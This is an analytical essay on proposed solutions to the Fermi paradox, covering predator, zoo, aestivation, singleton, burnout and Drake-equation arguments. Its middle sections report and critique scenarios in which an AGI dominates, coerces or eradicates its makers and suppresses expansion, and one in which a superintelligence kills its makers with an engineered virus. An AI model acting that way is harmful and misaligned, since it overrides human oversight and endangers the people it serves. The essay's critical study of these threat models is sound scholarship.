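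Finally, a weak civilisation may suddenly become a strong one. Humans went from the first radio transmissions to the Moon in about 75 years, so a neighbour that looks harmless could become dangerous in less time than it takes to exchange messages with it. That is a reason to attack early, but it also makes attacks less reliable. If a civilisation detects a target 1,000 light-years away and immediately launches a strike at half the speed of light, the strike arrives 3,000 years after the detected light left the target. By then the target may have colonies elsewhere.

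The argument concludes that everyone should hide, and should destroy any other civilisation they find. But whether striking is safer than hiding depends on something the premises leave out, the risk that a strike gives away the striker. Suppose that a neighbour left alone will one day destroy us with probability p. A strike would certainly remove it, but would lead somebody else to destroy us with probability q. Striking is safer only if q is smaller than p. If n other civilisations are watching, and each has an independent chance r of tracing the strike and punishing it, then

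q = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of leaving a newcomer alone (p) is 5% and that each watcher adds a 0.1% risk to striking it (r). With ten watchers the total risk of striking (q) is about 1%, so it makes sense to strike, but with a hundred it is 9.5%, so it makes sense to hide. For any fixed r, the risk of striking grows with the number of watchers. Civilisations therefore have less reason to attack in a crowded galaxy, which is the kind the dark forest argument tries to explain, even though the argument relies on attacks to keep the galaxy quiet. If everyone hides and nobody attacks, a civilisation that carelessly broadcasts will survive, and others should be able to hear it.

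### Survival of the inconspicuous

Kent saw this difficulty in his essay, which he wrote in 2005 and posted online in 2011 after *Science* had rejected it. His explanation doesn't require every civilisation to work out the same strategy. He supposes that life arises fairly often, that species from different planets meet fairly often, and that these meetings often leave a conspicuous species extinct or much reduced. Evolution on a galactic scale would then leave mostly species that are hard to notice. Some would hide on purpose, while others might lack the "wit, gumption, or interest" to advertise themselves, or take a form that nobody recognises as alive.

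On Earth, many successful species live in plain view of their competitors. Kent argues that space may be different because habitable planets are very far apart, so a predator may have no easy way to find an inhabited one unless the inhabitants reveal themselves. Some object that an advanced civilisation would have no use for Earth. Kent answers that conquest might take so few resources that three bored alien students could do it with borrowed lab equipment.

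However, attacking a conspicuous planet can expose the attacker, because observers elsewhere will notice that the planet has gone quiet and may come looking for whoever is there now. The attacker could keep the old signals running, but then the planet would stay visible and the Fermi paradox would remain unexplained. It could make the conquest look like self-destruction, but that stops being believable if several neighbours seem to destroy themselves within a short time. And if fear of being seen deters every potential attacker, conspicuous species are safe.

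Kent's solution is a mixed population in which some species attack anything they see, some watch for attackers before deciding what to do, and some keep quiet. Even a timid species might attack a noisy neighbour, since the noise could draw predators to the area. This raises p in the calculation above.

A mixed population removes the contradiction, but it also means that some conspicuous species will survive. Kent claims only that evolution has greatly suppressed conspicuousness, and he admits that this isn't obviously the most likely outcome. Even great suppression may not be enough to resolve the paradox. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) points out that it would help little if only 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves. The same applies to predators that miss one target in a hundred. Kent also wonders why, if one predator tried to dominate the galaxy and another defeated it, the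 winner didn't come to dominate instead. Another of his scenarios has a single dominant predator that stays as stealthy as possible, but that is much closer to Brin's deadly probes than to a forest full of hunters.

### A zoo with one keeper

In the zoo hypothesis, which John Ball proposed in 1973, older civilisations know about us and avoid contact. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) says that both this and Fogg's related interdict hypothesis of 1987 assume a uniform policy among advanced civilisations, which conflicts with non-exclusiveness. The conflict disappears if the first civilisation to spread enforces the policy on everyone else, which it could do without killing anyone. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković note in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that if we lived in such a civilisation's territory, its rule would look to us like universal agreement, even if others were breaking it far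 away.

Centauri Dreams' *Galactic 'Nature Preserves' over Deep Time* (2024) discusses a paper in which Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch conclude that either the zoo hypothesis is true or technological civilisations are rare. They reason that if there had been many civilisations, some would have been unusually keen to colonise, but we see no such civilisations.

The novelist James Cambias objects that the zoo's inhabitants would notice their keepers, because any civilisation capable of large-scale interstellar operations gives off heat, radio waves and laser light. The keepers would also have to guard the zoo for geological ages and warn other starfaring civilisations to stay out. On Amri Wandel's argument, the keepers might not have to hide until the inhabitants could detect them, which for humans means the last few centuries. But a reader of Centauri Dreams replied that Earth must have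 been off limits to settlers for its entire history, or they would be living here instead of us. That seems right, so the keepers would have had to exclude other civilisations for billions of years, even if they needed to hide from us for only centuries.

Brin called the zoo theory almost impossible to test. Centauri Dreams' *The Rest is Silence* (2025) makes the broader point that we can't yet distinguish an empty universe from one full of civilisations we haven't found. Our failure to detect anyone therefore gives no reason to prefer a perfectly run zoo to the simpler possibility that nobody is there.

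### The aestivation hypothesis

Cambias's point about waste heat would matter less if the older civilisation were dormant. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that early civilisations have taken control of large territories and are now waiting for the universe to cool. They call this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers.

The reason for waiting comes from the physics of computing. Erasing one bit of information in surroundings at temperature T uses at least

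E = kT ln 2

of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. A computer can avoid most erasures by working in reversible steps, but it still has to erase bits when it corrects errors. The background radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years the temperature of empty space will level off near 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees, and each unit of energy will then pay for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures. The practical gain would probably be smaller. Sandberg and colleagues also describe a more realistic machine that runs at 10⁻⁸ degrees, and by the same formula its gain is about 300 million.

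The hypothesis assumes that some civilisations matured long before ours, can spread over large volumes of space, have solved their internal coordination problems, and can hold their territory against others. It also assumes that at least some of them choose to sleep and that they are nearly invisible while they do.

A sleeping civilisation could plausibly stay invisible, because stars turn only about 0.07% of their mass into radiation over their lifetimes, so it would lose little by letting them burn. But some sleeping civilisations would still be easy to see. Galaxies can lose dark matter when they collide, and a civilisation that wanted to save it would have to move whole galaxies out of the way, work that could shine as brightly as 500 trillion suns. Sandberg and colleagues take the absence of such engineering as evidence against sleeping civilisations of this kind in the regions astronomers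 have surveyed.

A civilisation that slept without precautions might wake to find latecomers had taken its territory. Sandberg and colleagues therefore expect it to leave machines on watch to stop newcomers from wasting resources and its own members from starting early. They think one plausible rule is a ban on launching self-replicating probes for large-scale colonisation. The machines could be small and few, provided they kept adding backup copies.

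Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that there is no reason to sleep. They think the limit on computation is negentropy, the amount by which a system is less disordered than it could be. Erasing one bit of error uses one bit of negentropy at any temperature. For example, an engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power the erasures and move the disorder into the cold one, without releasing heat into the background radiation. This can go on until the two objects reach the same temperature, and it erases as many bits today as it would a trillion years from now.

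On this account, waiting helps a civilisation only once it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up every temperature difference within it. The universe is far from that point, since it is still full of burning stars. The cooling of space gives a civilisation another reason to expand, because it can use inert matter to build containers for background radiation and put the disorder there. Bennett and colleagues warn that their model is crude, and that a finite supply of background radiation could invalidate both sides' conclusions.

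If they are right, the guards still make sense, because any civilisation that values its resources has a reason to keep rivals away. But a civilisation with no reason to sleep should be using those resources, so Cambias's objection about heat applies again.

### Why has nobody stopped us?

Whether suppression fits the fact that we are still here depends on what triggers the enforcer and how far away it is.

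Suppose that it reacts to radio. A signal takes d years to reach an outpost d light-years away, and a strike at a share β of light speed takes another d/β years to come back. If we have been detectable for t years, a strike could have reached us by now only from within

d = t / (1 + 1/β).

Humans have been broadcasting for about a century, so a strike in response, even one travelling at the speed of light, could have reached Earth by now only from within 50 light-years. Roughly 2,000 stars lie that close, about one in a hundred million of the galaxy's stars. An enforcer could instead react to oxygen in a planet's atmosphere, which can be a sign of life. Earth's atmosphere has contained oxygen for well over a billion years. The table uses one billion years and ignores the expansion of space.

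| Speed of the strike | Greatest distance if radio is the trigger (100 years) | Greatest distance if oxygen is the trigger (1 billion years) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of light | 50 light-years | 500 million light-years |
| 50% of light speed | 33 light-years | 333 million light-years |
| 10% of light speed | 9 light-years | 91 million light-years |
| Voyager spacecraft (about 0.006%) | 0.006 light-years | 57,000 light-years |

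The radio column rules out only nearby enforcers that respond quickly, but this is a serious problem for the deadly probes hypothesis, because in Benford's version the probes fill the galaxy. If one were waiting at every star, the nearest would be about four light-years away. Even at a tenth of light speed, its strike would have arrived less than 50 years after it could first have picked up our radio signals.

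An enforcer with fewer outposts could have missed us so far, but it would be worse at stopping newcomers from spreading. If the nearest outpost is 1,000 light-years away, a newcomer has at least 2,000 years after its first broadcast before a strike arrives, or 11,000 if the strike travels at a tenth of light speed. In the slower case, ships that the newcomer launched at the same speed 1,000 years after that broadcast would be 1,000 light-years from home when the strike arrived.

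More newcomers would also be broadcasting at any one time. Suppose that a new one starts somewhere in the galaxy every 1,000 years. If the enforcer silences each after 50 years, we would have only about a 5% chance of being able to detect one at a given moment, even with perfect receivers. If each lasts 2,000 years, we would expect about two to be detectable.

The oxygen column rules out much more, because an enforcer travelling at a tenth of light speed from anywhere in the Milky Way, or from many other galaxies, would have had time to sterilise Earth long before animals evolved. Sandberg and colleagues likewise argue that our existence is incompatible with the simplest way of controlling newcomers, which is to prevent them from arising. Brin adds that Earth had only simple, bacteria-like organisms for two billion years, and that visitors who left rubbish behind would have changed the history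 of life here. An enforcer that destroys every living planet it can find must therefore have overlooked ours or be very far away.

That leaves enforcers that haven't heard us yet, that respond slowly, or that tolerate radio. Zookeepers and the guards of a sleeping civilisation could belong to the last group. If they act only against self-replicating probes, our survival isn't evidence for or against them, because humans have never launched one. But a guard 1,000 light-years away would learn of a launch 1,000 years late, so a strict ban probably needs guards in or near every system where someone might break it. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) reports that searches for alien artefacts in the solar system have found nothing, although they could easily have missed something small.

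## The view that a race within each civilisation keeps it at home

A contest among the states, companies or machines of one civilisation could be won by a ruler that wants to keep that civilisation at home. This ruler would have to watch only one planetary system, whereas an enforcer policing the galaxy would have to watch all of them. The contest could also destroy everyone capable of leaving.

### One decision-maker at the top

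Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) gives the most general description of a winner. A singleton is a world order in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls the major features of its territory, such as taxes and the allocation of land. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or a population whose members all hold the same basic values. It doesn't have to run everyone's life. Bostrom imagines a machine that enforces a few background rules, for instance to guarantee security, and that the inhabitants hardly ever notice.

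A singleton can arise without any race, perhaps because states agree to merge after a terrible war. But Bostrom thinks one could also plausibly arise if a group gets a decisive lead in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) and uses it to stop others from catching up. He considers it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Human organisation has already grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to nations and international bodies. Better surveillance and lie detection would help a central power continue this trend, although widespread cryptography might hinder it. *Singleton*, a glossary entry on the forum LessWrong, adds that a singleton may wipe out its civilisation after taking over.

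Under this definition, a singleton could send probes to every galaxy within reach and remain a singleton, as long as it kept control of them. However, Bostrom specifies that a world government doesn't count as a singleton if independent space colonies exist within reach of Earth. A colony that stops obeying therefore ends the singleton, so the ruler has a reason to worry about every ship that leaves.

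### The domination argument

*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, treats the absence of visible alien civilisations as evidence that AI usually ends up in charge and then suppresses expansion. In the author's view, either humanity is first, or something prevents civilisations like ours from ever making changes big enough to notice from far away. The author finds it easy to argue that we are early but much harder to argue that we are first, and so asks what could stop everyone else.

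Three premises lead to the answer:

- A large footprint requires an enormous amount of computing, because nobody could design, plan and coordinate industry on that scale without it.
- Once a civilisation has that much computing, economic pressure leads it to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most intellectual work, before it expands far into space. AGI is the nearer prize and has more uses.
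- Left to themselves, humans would not keep their footprint small for long.

If all three hold, every civilisation reaches AGI before it can expand, and would have expanded without it. The author concludes that AGI stops them, and that it could do so by eradication, persuasion or coercion. Persuasion has to win over everyone permanently, which might be harder, even for a superintelligent machine, than blocking those who disagree. Eradication works only if the machine destroys its makers and also chooses not to expand. The author considers coercion the most likely, since an AI might come to see open-ended expansion as dangerous, immoral or destabilising. All three routes require a "dominating" AGI, one powerful enough to impose an outcome on a whole civilisation, and the author thinks people working on AI alignment should take this into account.

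Others who write about AI and the Fermi paradox accept that AI comes before large-scale expansion. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* lists six things a civilisation needs before it can run a self-extending industry in space, including strategic AI, autonomous robots and off-planet manufacturing. Yet the paper concludes that expansion then takes so few resources and is so useful that not everyone will refuse it. The three premises show that an AI could stop expansion, but they give no reason to think it would want to. The author infers the motive from the silence.

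The conclusion therefore depends on the opening choice between being first and being stopped, which leaves out other possibilities. The sky could look empty because no expander has started close enough for us to see, even if we aren't the first civilisation in the universe. If civilisations are that rare, few or none within sight ever built an AGI, so the empty sky is no evidence about what AGIs do. The author grants that humanity could be early and the barrier weaker, but gives this combination only a modest probability.

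A commenter objected that we see no large civilisations of machines either, so whether machines dominate their makers is a separate question. If civilisations often hand over to AI, the AIs must tend to destroy themselves along with their surroundings, or stay inconspicuous, perhaps to hide from others or because their technology is very efficient. The commenter also suspected that our searches may not be good enough yet, just as astronomers took a long time to detect any planets around other stars, and then a long time to detect any the size of Earth.

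The author replied that the silence is harder to explain if AI doesn't dominate. Both the biological civilisation and its machines must then stay small, and it is especially hard to believe that biological creatures would all hold back. If an AI dominates, only the AI has to choose to stay small, because it could have consistent long-run preferences and enforce them on everyone. The commenter answered that biological creatures are badly suited to long space journeys anyway and would have to re-engineer themselves heavily. That seems a good answer, and it removes most of the advantage the author claims for domination. If only machines can spread widely, we need to explain why they stay at home, and their power over their makers doesn't explain that.

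### Why a winner might forbid expansion

Hanson's blog post *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* suggests a motive for keeping a civilisation at home. He expects a much stronger world government within a few centuries, because human organisations have kept growing in size and scope and few people want less regulation of big problems. That government would manage economic competition, population growth and changes in values between generations. Independent colonies would undo this work, because they could multiply without limit, adopt other values and outcompete industries at home. They would also lower the status of the people running the central government.

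The government could try to control its colonies, but Hanson thinks that distance makes this very hard. Colonists can't wait years for approval of every decision. If even one group of descendants escaped and kept expanding, it would undo the government's success in controlling the rest, and an escape becomes more likely as colonies multiply and move further apart. Rulers who value their regulations highly may prefer to ban colonisation beyond some manageable distance.

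The philosopher Émile Torres makes the related point in Nautilus that a government can keep the peace only if its police and courts respond in time. A colony 25 light-years away would wait at least 50 years for a response to a call for help.

Uncontrolled settlement might also waste resources. *Burning the cosmic commons* (Hanson, 1998) models interstellar colonists and argues that selection may eventually determine how they behave at the frontier, including how long they stay at each stop and how many seeds they send on. Bostrom cites this model when he says a singleton could prevent a colonisation race that burns up shared resources. But a singleton could do so by expanding slowly under central direction, so waste is a reason to control colonisation but only a weak reason to forbid it.

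A ban could also be a safety measure. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (JordanStone, 2025) describes disasters that could destroy a civilisation however many stars it occupies. Self-replicating machines could find and destroy every settlement. Strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact, could spread from world to world. Vacuum decay, also hypothetical, would start if enough concentrated energy tipped empty space into a more stable state. A bubble of altered physics would then expand at the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. JordanStone is certain that the machines are possible, and guesses that the chance of being possible is 50% for vacuum decay and 20% for strange matter.

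Spreading out protects a civilisation from asteroids and nuclear war, because other settlements survive. If a disaster can itself spread, more settlements mean more places where somebody could start it. Suppose that each of N settlements has an independent chance p per year of doing so. The chance that at least one does within t years is

1 − (1 − p)^(N × t).

If p is one in a trillion, a civilisation in a single planetary system has about a 0.1% chance of disaster over a billion years, while one spread across a hundred million systems has a 63% chance within 10,000 years. JordanStone concludes that disaster is practically certain eventually, and calls for a ban on interstellar travel until someone works out how to prevent such a disaster.

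The calculation assumes that these disasters are physically possible and that the risk per settlement never falls. If settlements keep getting better at prevention, the chance that such a disaster ever happens can stay well below 100%, even over billions of years.

JordanStone's ban would also be temporary, and the conditions for lifting it are revealing. A system of government would have to:

- spread ahead of the settlers or along with them;
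- resist every attempt to overthrow or evade it;
- know every route to such a disaster;
- observe any activity that might lead to one;
- have the power to stop it;
- absorb or work with any alien civilisation that emerges.

JordanStone remarks that some of these conditions basically describe God, and suggests that people might need to build a superintelligence first. A superintelligence that met the conditions would travel to the stars before its makers or with them, so anyone who followed this argument would only delay expansion.

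### Why a winner might expand anyway

Even with no rivals left at home, a winner can't rule out rivals elsewhere. Armstrong and Sandberg's reluctant civilisations grab the universe for this reason. Hanson admits that a ban on expansion would put a civilisation at a great disadvantage if it ever met an expander. He thinks the authorities might not care, because the meeting could be a billion years away and they could tell themselves that expanders may not exist. That sounds right for human officials, but less so for the machine in the domination argument. An AI with consistent preferences over the very long run might keep up a ban, but it would also take a threat a billion years away seriously.

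A state that bans its own expeditions doesn't stop other states from sending theirs. In the early fifteenth century, Ming China sent some of the largest fleets yet built as far as East Africa, and then its rulers ended the voyages. European states, which the Ming rulers didn't control, crossed the oceans instead.

Even a winner with no interest in conquest has a reason to send something. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* lists several uses for small probes, among them studying living planets and keeping copies of a civilisation's knowledge and genomes where no local catastrophe can reach them. A ten-kilogram probe moving at 1% of light speed carries about 45 trillion joules, as much energy as sunlight delivers to one square kilometre near Earth in nine hours. Let p be the chance per billion years that a catastrophe destroys a civilisation without backups, V the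 value it puts on its own survival and heritage, and c the cost of the backups. Sending them is rational if

p × V > c.

Because c is tiny, almost any civilisation that cares about its future should send backups. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* uses this argument against the astrophysicist Sergei Popov, who proposed in 2026 that rational AI would make large-scale galactic expansion unattractive if the motives for it were mainly prestige and romance. An AI could well lose interest in both and still want backups to protect against disaster.

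But the inequality leaves out what worries Hanson and JordanStone, that the colonies or machines sent out as insurance may themselves be dangerous. Let r be the chance, over the same period, that sending them costs the civilisation everything it values, through a rebellious colony or a runaway machine. If the backups otherwise protect it fully, the condition becomes

(p − r) × V > c.

With c close to zero, the decision depends on whether p is larger than r. For human settlers r might well be larger, since nobody can guarantee what their descendants will want. An AI might have a much smaller r, because it could send copies of itself, or archives that can't reproduce. A ban therefore makes less sense for a ruler that can send copies of itself than for one that distrusts its colonists. This counts against the domination argument, in which the ruler is an AI. A ruler that wants more computing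 power, or almost anything else made from matter and energy, has a further reason to colonise.

Even if a ruler decides to stay at home and unseen, staying hidden requires total social control, as the astronomer Milan Ćirković, who co-proposed the aestivation hypothesis, has pointed out. A single group with a powerful transmitter or a self-replicating probe could end the silence. A reader of *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* noted that thousands of people a year escape from North Korea, the country with the strictest limits on emigration, and asked what sort of tyranny could hold that number at zero forever. Ćirković also objected that Torres's case against colonising space would morally justify rigid, repressive control of humanity's future on Earth.

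### A contest that nobody survives

Even a race that nobody wins can keep a civilisation at home, if it ruins all the contestants. To explain the silence, the disaster must come before anyone launches a self-replicating probe, and leave nobody and nothing able to launch one later. The timing rules out many spectacular disasters. JordanStone reports that Sandberg assessed ways humans might wreck the whole solar system and found that they could not explain the Fermi paradox. Most would need technology far beyond what interstellar travel requires.

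Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician who killed three people in a bombing campaign against industrial society between 1978 and 1995, proposed a mechanism in his book *Anti-Tech Revolution*. It involves self-propagating systems, by which he meant groups such as nations and corporations that act to preserve themselves and grow. While these groups are small and scattered, the failure of one does only local damage, and natural selection continues among the rest.

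With fast worldwide transport and communication, only dozens or perhaps hundreds of groups are big enough to compete for global dominance, so selection has few candidates to act on. The breakdown of any one of them can also disrupt the whole world. Kaczynski expected everything to collapse after a few failures, long before selection could produce a mechanism like the one that stops an animal's cells from competing destructively. Meanwhile, competition would damage the climate, the air and the oceans so badly that perhaps only bacteria, algae and other very simple organisms would survive.

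The inventor Ray Kurzweil had argued, much like Hart, that if there were many civilisations, nobody could believe that every one had destroyed itself. Kaczynski answered that Kurzweil would be right if civilisations destroyed themselves by chance, but not if all technological civilisations went through the same process.

A process shared by all civilisations is the right kind of answer to Kurzweil, but this one may not have the outcome Kaczynski expected. Having only a few competitors also makes it easier for one to defeat the others, or for all to reach an agreement. Bostrom extrapolates from the same growth in the scale of human organisation and arrives at a singleton. Kaczynski's mechanism also depends on fast connections, so it would not work between stars, where news of a collapse takes years to arrive. A civilisation that set up a few self-sufficient colonies around other stars before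 collapsing would escape it.

### Burnout

Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, describe a collapse that doesn't require anyone to fight. They start from research on cities by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, who found that wages, patents, crime and disease increase faster than population. If N is the population, these quantities are proportional to N^β, with β around 1.2, so a city twice as large has about 2.3 times as much of each. The proposed reason is that people in larger cities have more contact with one another. Bettencourt's group described the growth of a city by

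dN/dt = (Y₀/E) × N^β − (R/E) × N,

where Y₀ sets the level of resources, R is what it takes to maintain one person, and E is what it takes to add one. When β is greater than 1, a growing population becomes infinite within a finite time. A real city would run out of supplies first and collapse, unless an innovation changed the numbers in the equation and restarted the clock.

Each restart buys less time than the one before. The interval until the next crisis is roughly proportional to

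1 / N^(β − 1),

where N is the population at the restart. With β at 1.2, a population 32 times larger has half as long. Eventually crises arrive faster than people can innovate, which Wong and Bartlett call asymptotic burnout. They suggest that the internet may have turned humanity into something like one global city, and that exchanges between AI systems could push β higher. If β exceeds 2, they calculate, the intervals shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and collapse has a deadline. Below 2, a civilisation could in theory last forever by meeting every crisis in time, although some shock would probably make it miss one.

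The threshold of 2 for β holds if the population grows by about the same amount from one restart to the next. If it grows by the same factor each time, the intervals between restarts add up to a finite total for any β above 1. With β at 1.2 and a population that doubles between restarts, that total is less than eight times the first interval. If the equation applied to whole civilisations, more of them would therefore face a deadline than Wong and Bartlett suppose.

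They allow for one way to avoid collapse, which they call homeostatic awakening. A civilisation may notice the danger and give up growth for stability. Their small-scale examples are the ban on chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and the reduction of the world's nuclear arsenal from more than 70,000 warheads to fewer than 14,000. They expect a civilisation that awakens to lose interest in cosmic expansion, so we would see no more sign of it than of one that collapsed.

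The weakest step is from cities to whole civilisations. Jackson and Criado-Perez (2024), in *Why the Fermi paradox may not be well explained*, object that a pattern at one level need not hold at another. Wong and Bartlett point to abandoned cities such as Angkor, Babylon and Chichén Itzá. Jackson and Criado-Perez reply that these were local failures, that successor societies took over the resources and knowledge, and that human civilisation as a whole has never collapsed. Societies can also learn from each other's crises. Even among cities the pattern isn't universal, since crime in India grows more slowly than population, with β at about 0.87. Jackson and Criado-Perez argue only that some civilisations would probably keep growing, which is enough to undermine the model as an answer to the Fermi paradox, though they don't claim to have disproved it.

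Human population growth also fits the equation badly. If β is above 1, the percentage growth rate should rise as the population does. The actual rate peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%.

Wong and Bartlett also think survivors, or another species, may build a new civilisation after a collapse. That makes the silence harder to explain. If each cycle took 10,000 years, one planet could produce 10,000 civilisations in 100 million years, and all of them would have to collapse before launching a probe.

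### AI as the filter

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) proposes a much faster route to collapse. He assumes that technological civilisations arise elsewhere in the Milky Way and all develop AI early on. He thinks competing groups will probably turn it into weapons before it becomes superintelligent. Because machines decide so quickly, a conflict could then escalate far beyond what anyone intended, perhaps to nuclear war. Later, a superintelligent machine might regard its makers as a nuisance and eliminate them, for example with an engineered virus.

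Garrett thinks that settling several planets would reduce the danger, because if disaster struck one, the others could learn from it. JordanStone advises the opposite, and they differ over whether the disaster could spread between planets. But Garrett expects AI to arrive before civilisations settle other planets, because progress in AI depends mostly on data and computing, while space travel also has to overcome limits on energy and materials and the harsh conditions of space.

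He puts the lifetime of a technological civilisation at 100 to 200 years. The Drake equation, which astronomers use to estimate how many civilisations we might detect, multiplies the rate at which they arise by how long they last. Garrett's optimistic figures for life and intelligence give one new civilisation in the galaxy per century, so

number active now ≈ 0.01 per year × 100 to 200 years = 1 to 2.

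Today's radio telescopes would probably miss so few, since they search only a small part of the sky at a time.

This can explain why we hear no signals, but not so easily why no civilisation has spread. At the same rate, 100 million civilisations would have arisen over the galaxy's ten billion years, and AI would have had to stop all of them before any expanded. In The Conversation, Garrett counts his 100 to 200 years from 1960, when humans became able to send and receive signals between the stars, so they end between 2060 and 2160. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* puts autonomous space industry 50 to 200 years from now, or between about 2076 and 2226. Both ranges are guesses, but they overlap enough that we could expect some civilisations to launch probes before AI stopped them.

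An even bigger problem is that a superintelligence that kills its makers could expand into space itself, and would be more capable of doing so than they were. Garrett says that a civilisation of machines would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread throughout the galaxy, and he takes the lack of any sign of one as further evidence for a filter. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) objects that if machines replace their makers, our searches should pick up the machines. One reader found it illogical that Garrett expects AI to help its makers explore space but apparently not to explore on its own.

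The objection has less force against the military version. Garrett describes nations that hand over power to competing autonomous systems, which then destroy the whole civilisation and themselves, so no machines remain to spread into space. But this war must come after AI can destroy a civilisation and while machines still depend on people for power and repairs, and Garrett himself doubts that a superintelligence would need them. The war must also leave no survivors who could rebuild.

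A machine could instead outlive its makers and stay where it is, as in the eradication branch of the domination argument. If its makers built it only to win a war, it might have no use for other stars once the enemy was gone. But it would still have reason to guard against asteroids and enemies it hadn't met yet, and placing a few copies around nearby stars would take almost none of its resources.

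## The view that no race is needed to explain the silence

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the philosopher Toby Ord argue that we never had good reason to expect other civilisations. They think the paradox comes from treating guesses about life elsewhere as measurements. Other writers accept that starfaring civilisations may be fairly common, but think they would spread too patchily to have reached us.

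### The Drake equation

Garrett's estimate used a shortened Drake equation. The astronomer Frank Drake wrote the full version in 1961 to organise a meeting on the search for signals from space. In it, N, the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy, is the product of seven factors:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

The table explains the factors and gives the ranges that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord consider plausible.

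| Factor | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| R | New stars in the galaxy per year | 1 to 100 |
| fp | Share of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| ne | Habitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| fl | Share of habitable planets where life begins | practically 0 to 1 |
| fi | Share of those where intelligence evolves | 0.001 to 1 |
| fc | Share of intelligent species that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
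| L | Years for which they stay detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

People usually put a single best guess for each factor into the Drake equation. The blog Slate Star Codex reports that this method puts the chance that we are alone in the galaxy below one in a million billion billion billion. But nobody knows most of these factors to within a power of ten, and a single value for N, the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, hides that uncertainty.

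### Nine uncertain factors

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord illustrate the mistake with an invented example. Suppose the chance that a civilisation arises at any one star is the product of nine factors. We know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The best guess for each is 0.1, so the best guess for the product is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is e^(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

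If we draw each factor at random from its range, multiply the nine results, and repeat this many times, the average is still 100 civilisations per galaxy, but about 21% of the galaxies are empty. A few high draws keep the average up. If all nine factors came out at 0.2, for example, a galaxy would have 51,200 civilisations. Only about 18% of draws give an expected number above 100, and half give fewer than nine.

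The draws are lopsided because each factor can be at most twice its best guess, but can be a tenth or even a thousandth of it. If three factors are 0.02 and the other six are 0.1, the expected number of civilizations falls from 100 to 0.8, and the galaxy has a nearly 50% chance of being empty. So the best guesses give the right average, but we can't be sure from an average of 100 that anyone is there.

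The real factors are much more uncertain. When Sandberg, Drexler and Ord drew at random from other researchers' published estimates, they found about one chance in three that we are alone in the galaxy. They then used the ranges in the table, giving each power of ten the same chance for every factor except the origin of life. The mean number of civilisations in the galaxy was about 27 million, and the median was 0.3. The chance that we are alone was 52% for the galaxy and 38% for the observable universe. Taking into account that we have seen nobody raises these figures to between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy and between 39% and 85% for the universe, depending on how much we assume the searches would have revealed.

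### How much depends on the origin of life

Much of this result comes from one factor, the share of habitable planets where life begins. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord calculate it as

fl = 1 − e^(−λVt),

where λ is the rate at which life starts in a given volume of suitable surroundings, V is that volume and t is the time available. The product λVt is the number of times we should expect life to start on one planet. They centre it on 1 and give it a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten, so 10⁵⁰ and 10⁻⁵⁰ are each only one standard deviation from the middle. In half of this distribution life starts on most habitable planets, and in most of the other half it hardly ever starts anywhere.

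They make the spread so wide because nobody knows how life began. One leading idea is that the first self-copying molecule was a chain of RNA, a relative of DNA built from four kinds of unit. If only one sequence worked and the units joined at random, each extra unit would divide the chance of success by four, so a chain 100 units longer would be about 10⁶⁰ times less likely. Many different sequences may work, and chemistry may favour some of them, but nobody knows how much either would help.

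A critic objected that the figure of 50 has no clear justification, and that no other factor gets this treatment. When the critic gave the origin of life a range taken from published estimates, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe fell to 0.004%, but the chance that we are alone in the galaxy stayed at about 50%. The next table shows a similar effect. Its first row gives the original results, and the other rows are approximate calculations that narrow the spread of λVt and leave the other six ranges unchanged.

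| Standard deviation of λVt | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| 50 powers of ten | 52% | 38% |
| 20 powers of ten | 48% | 25% |
| 10 powers of ten | 41% | 9% |
| 5 powers of ten | 31% | less than 1% |

The result for the galaxy is fairly robust, but the result for the universe depends almost entirely on the assumed spread. This dependence matters if probes can travel between galaxies, as Armstrong and Sandberg calculated they can.

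The critic also complained that the method is biased towards finding us alone, because a share can't be larger than 1 but can be arbitrarily small. Defenders of the paper replied that multiplying is the correct way to combine steps that all have to happen. The critic has a better point, which one defender conceded, about unknown routes to life. If life might also start in some way that nobody has thought of, life should be more common, but in this method extra uncertainty mostly extends the range of estimates downward.

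In the critic's preferred version, life begins on at least one habitable planet in a hundred, which leaves a 6% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and practically none that we are alone in the universe. That range relies on work from 2002 by Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis, who started by assuming that the share of planets where life begins was equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. As a commenter pointed out, this comes close to assuming the answer, because it allows only a 0.1% chance, before looking at any evidence, that life begins on fewer than one planet in a thousand.

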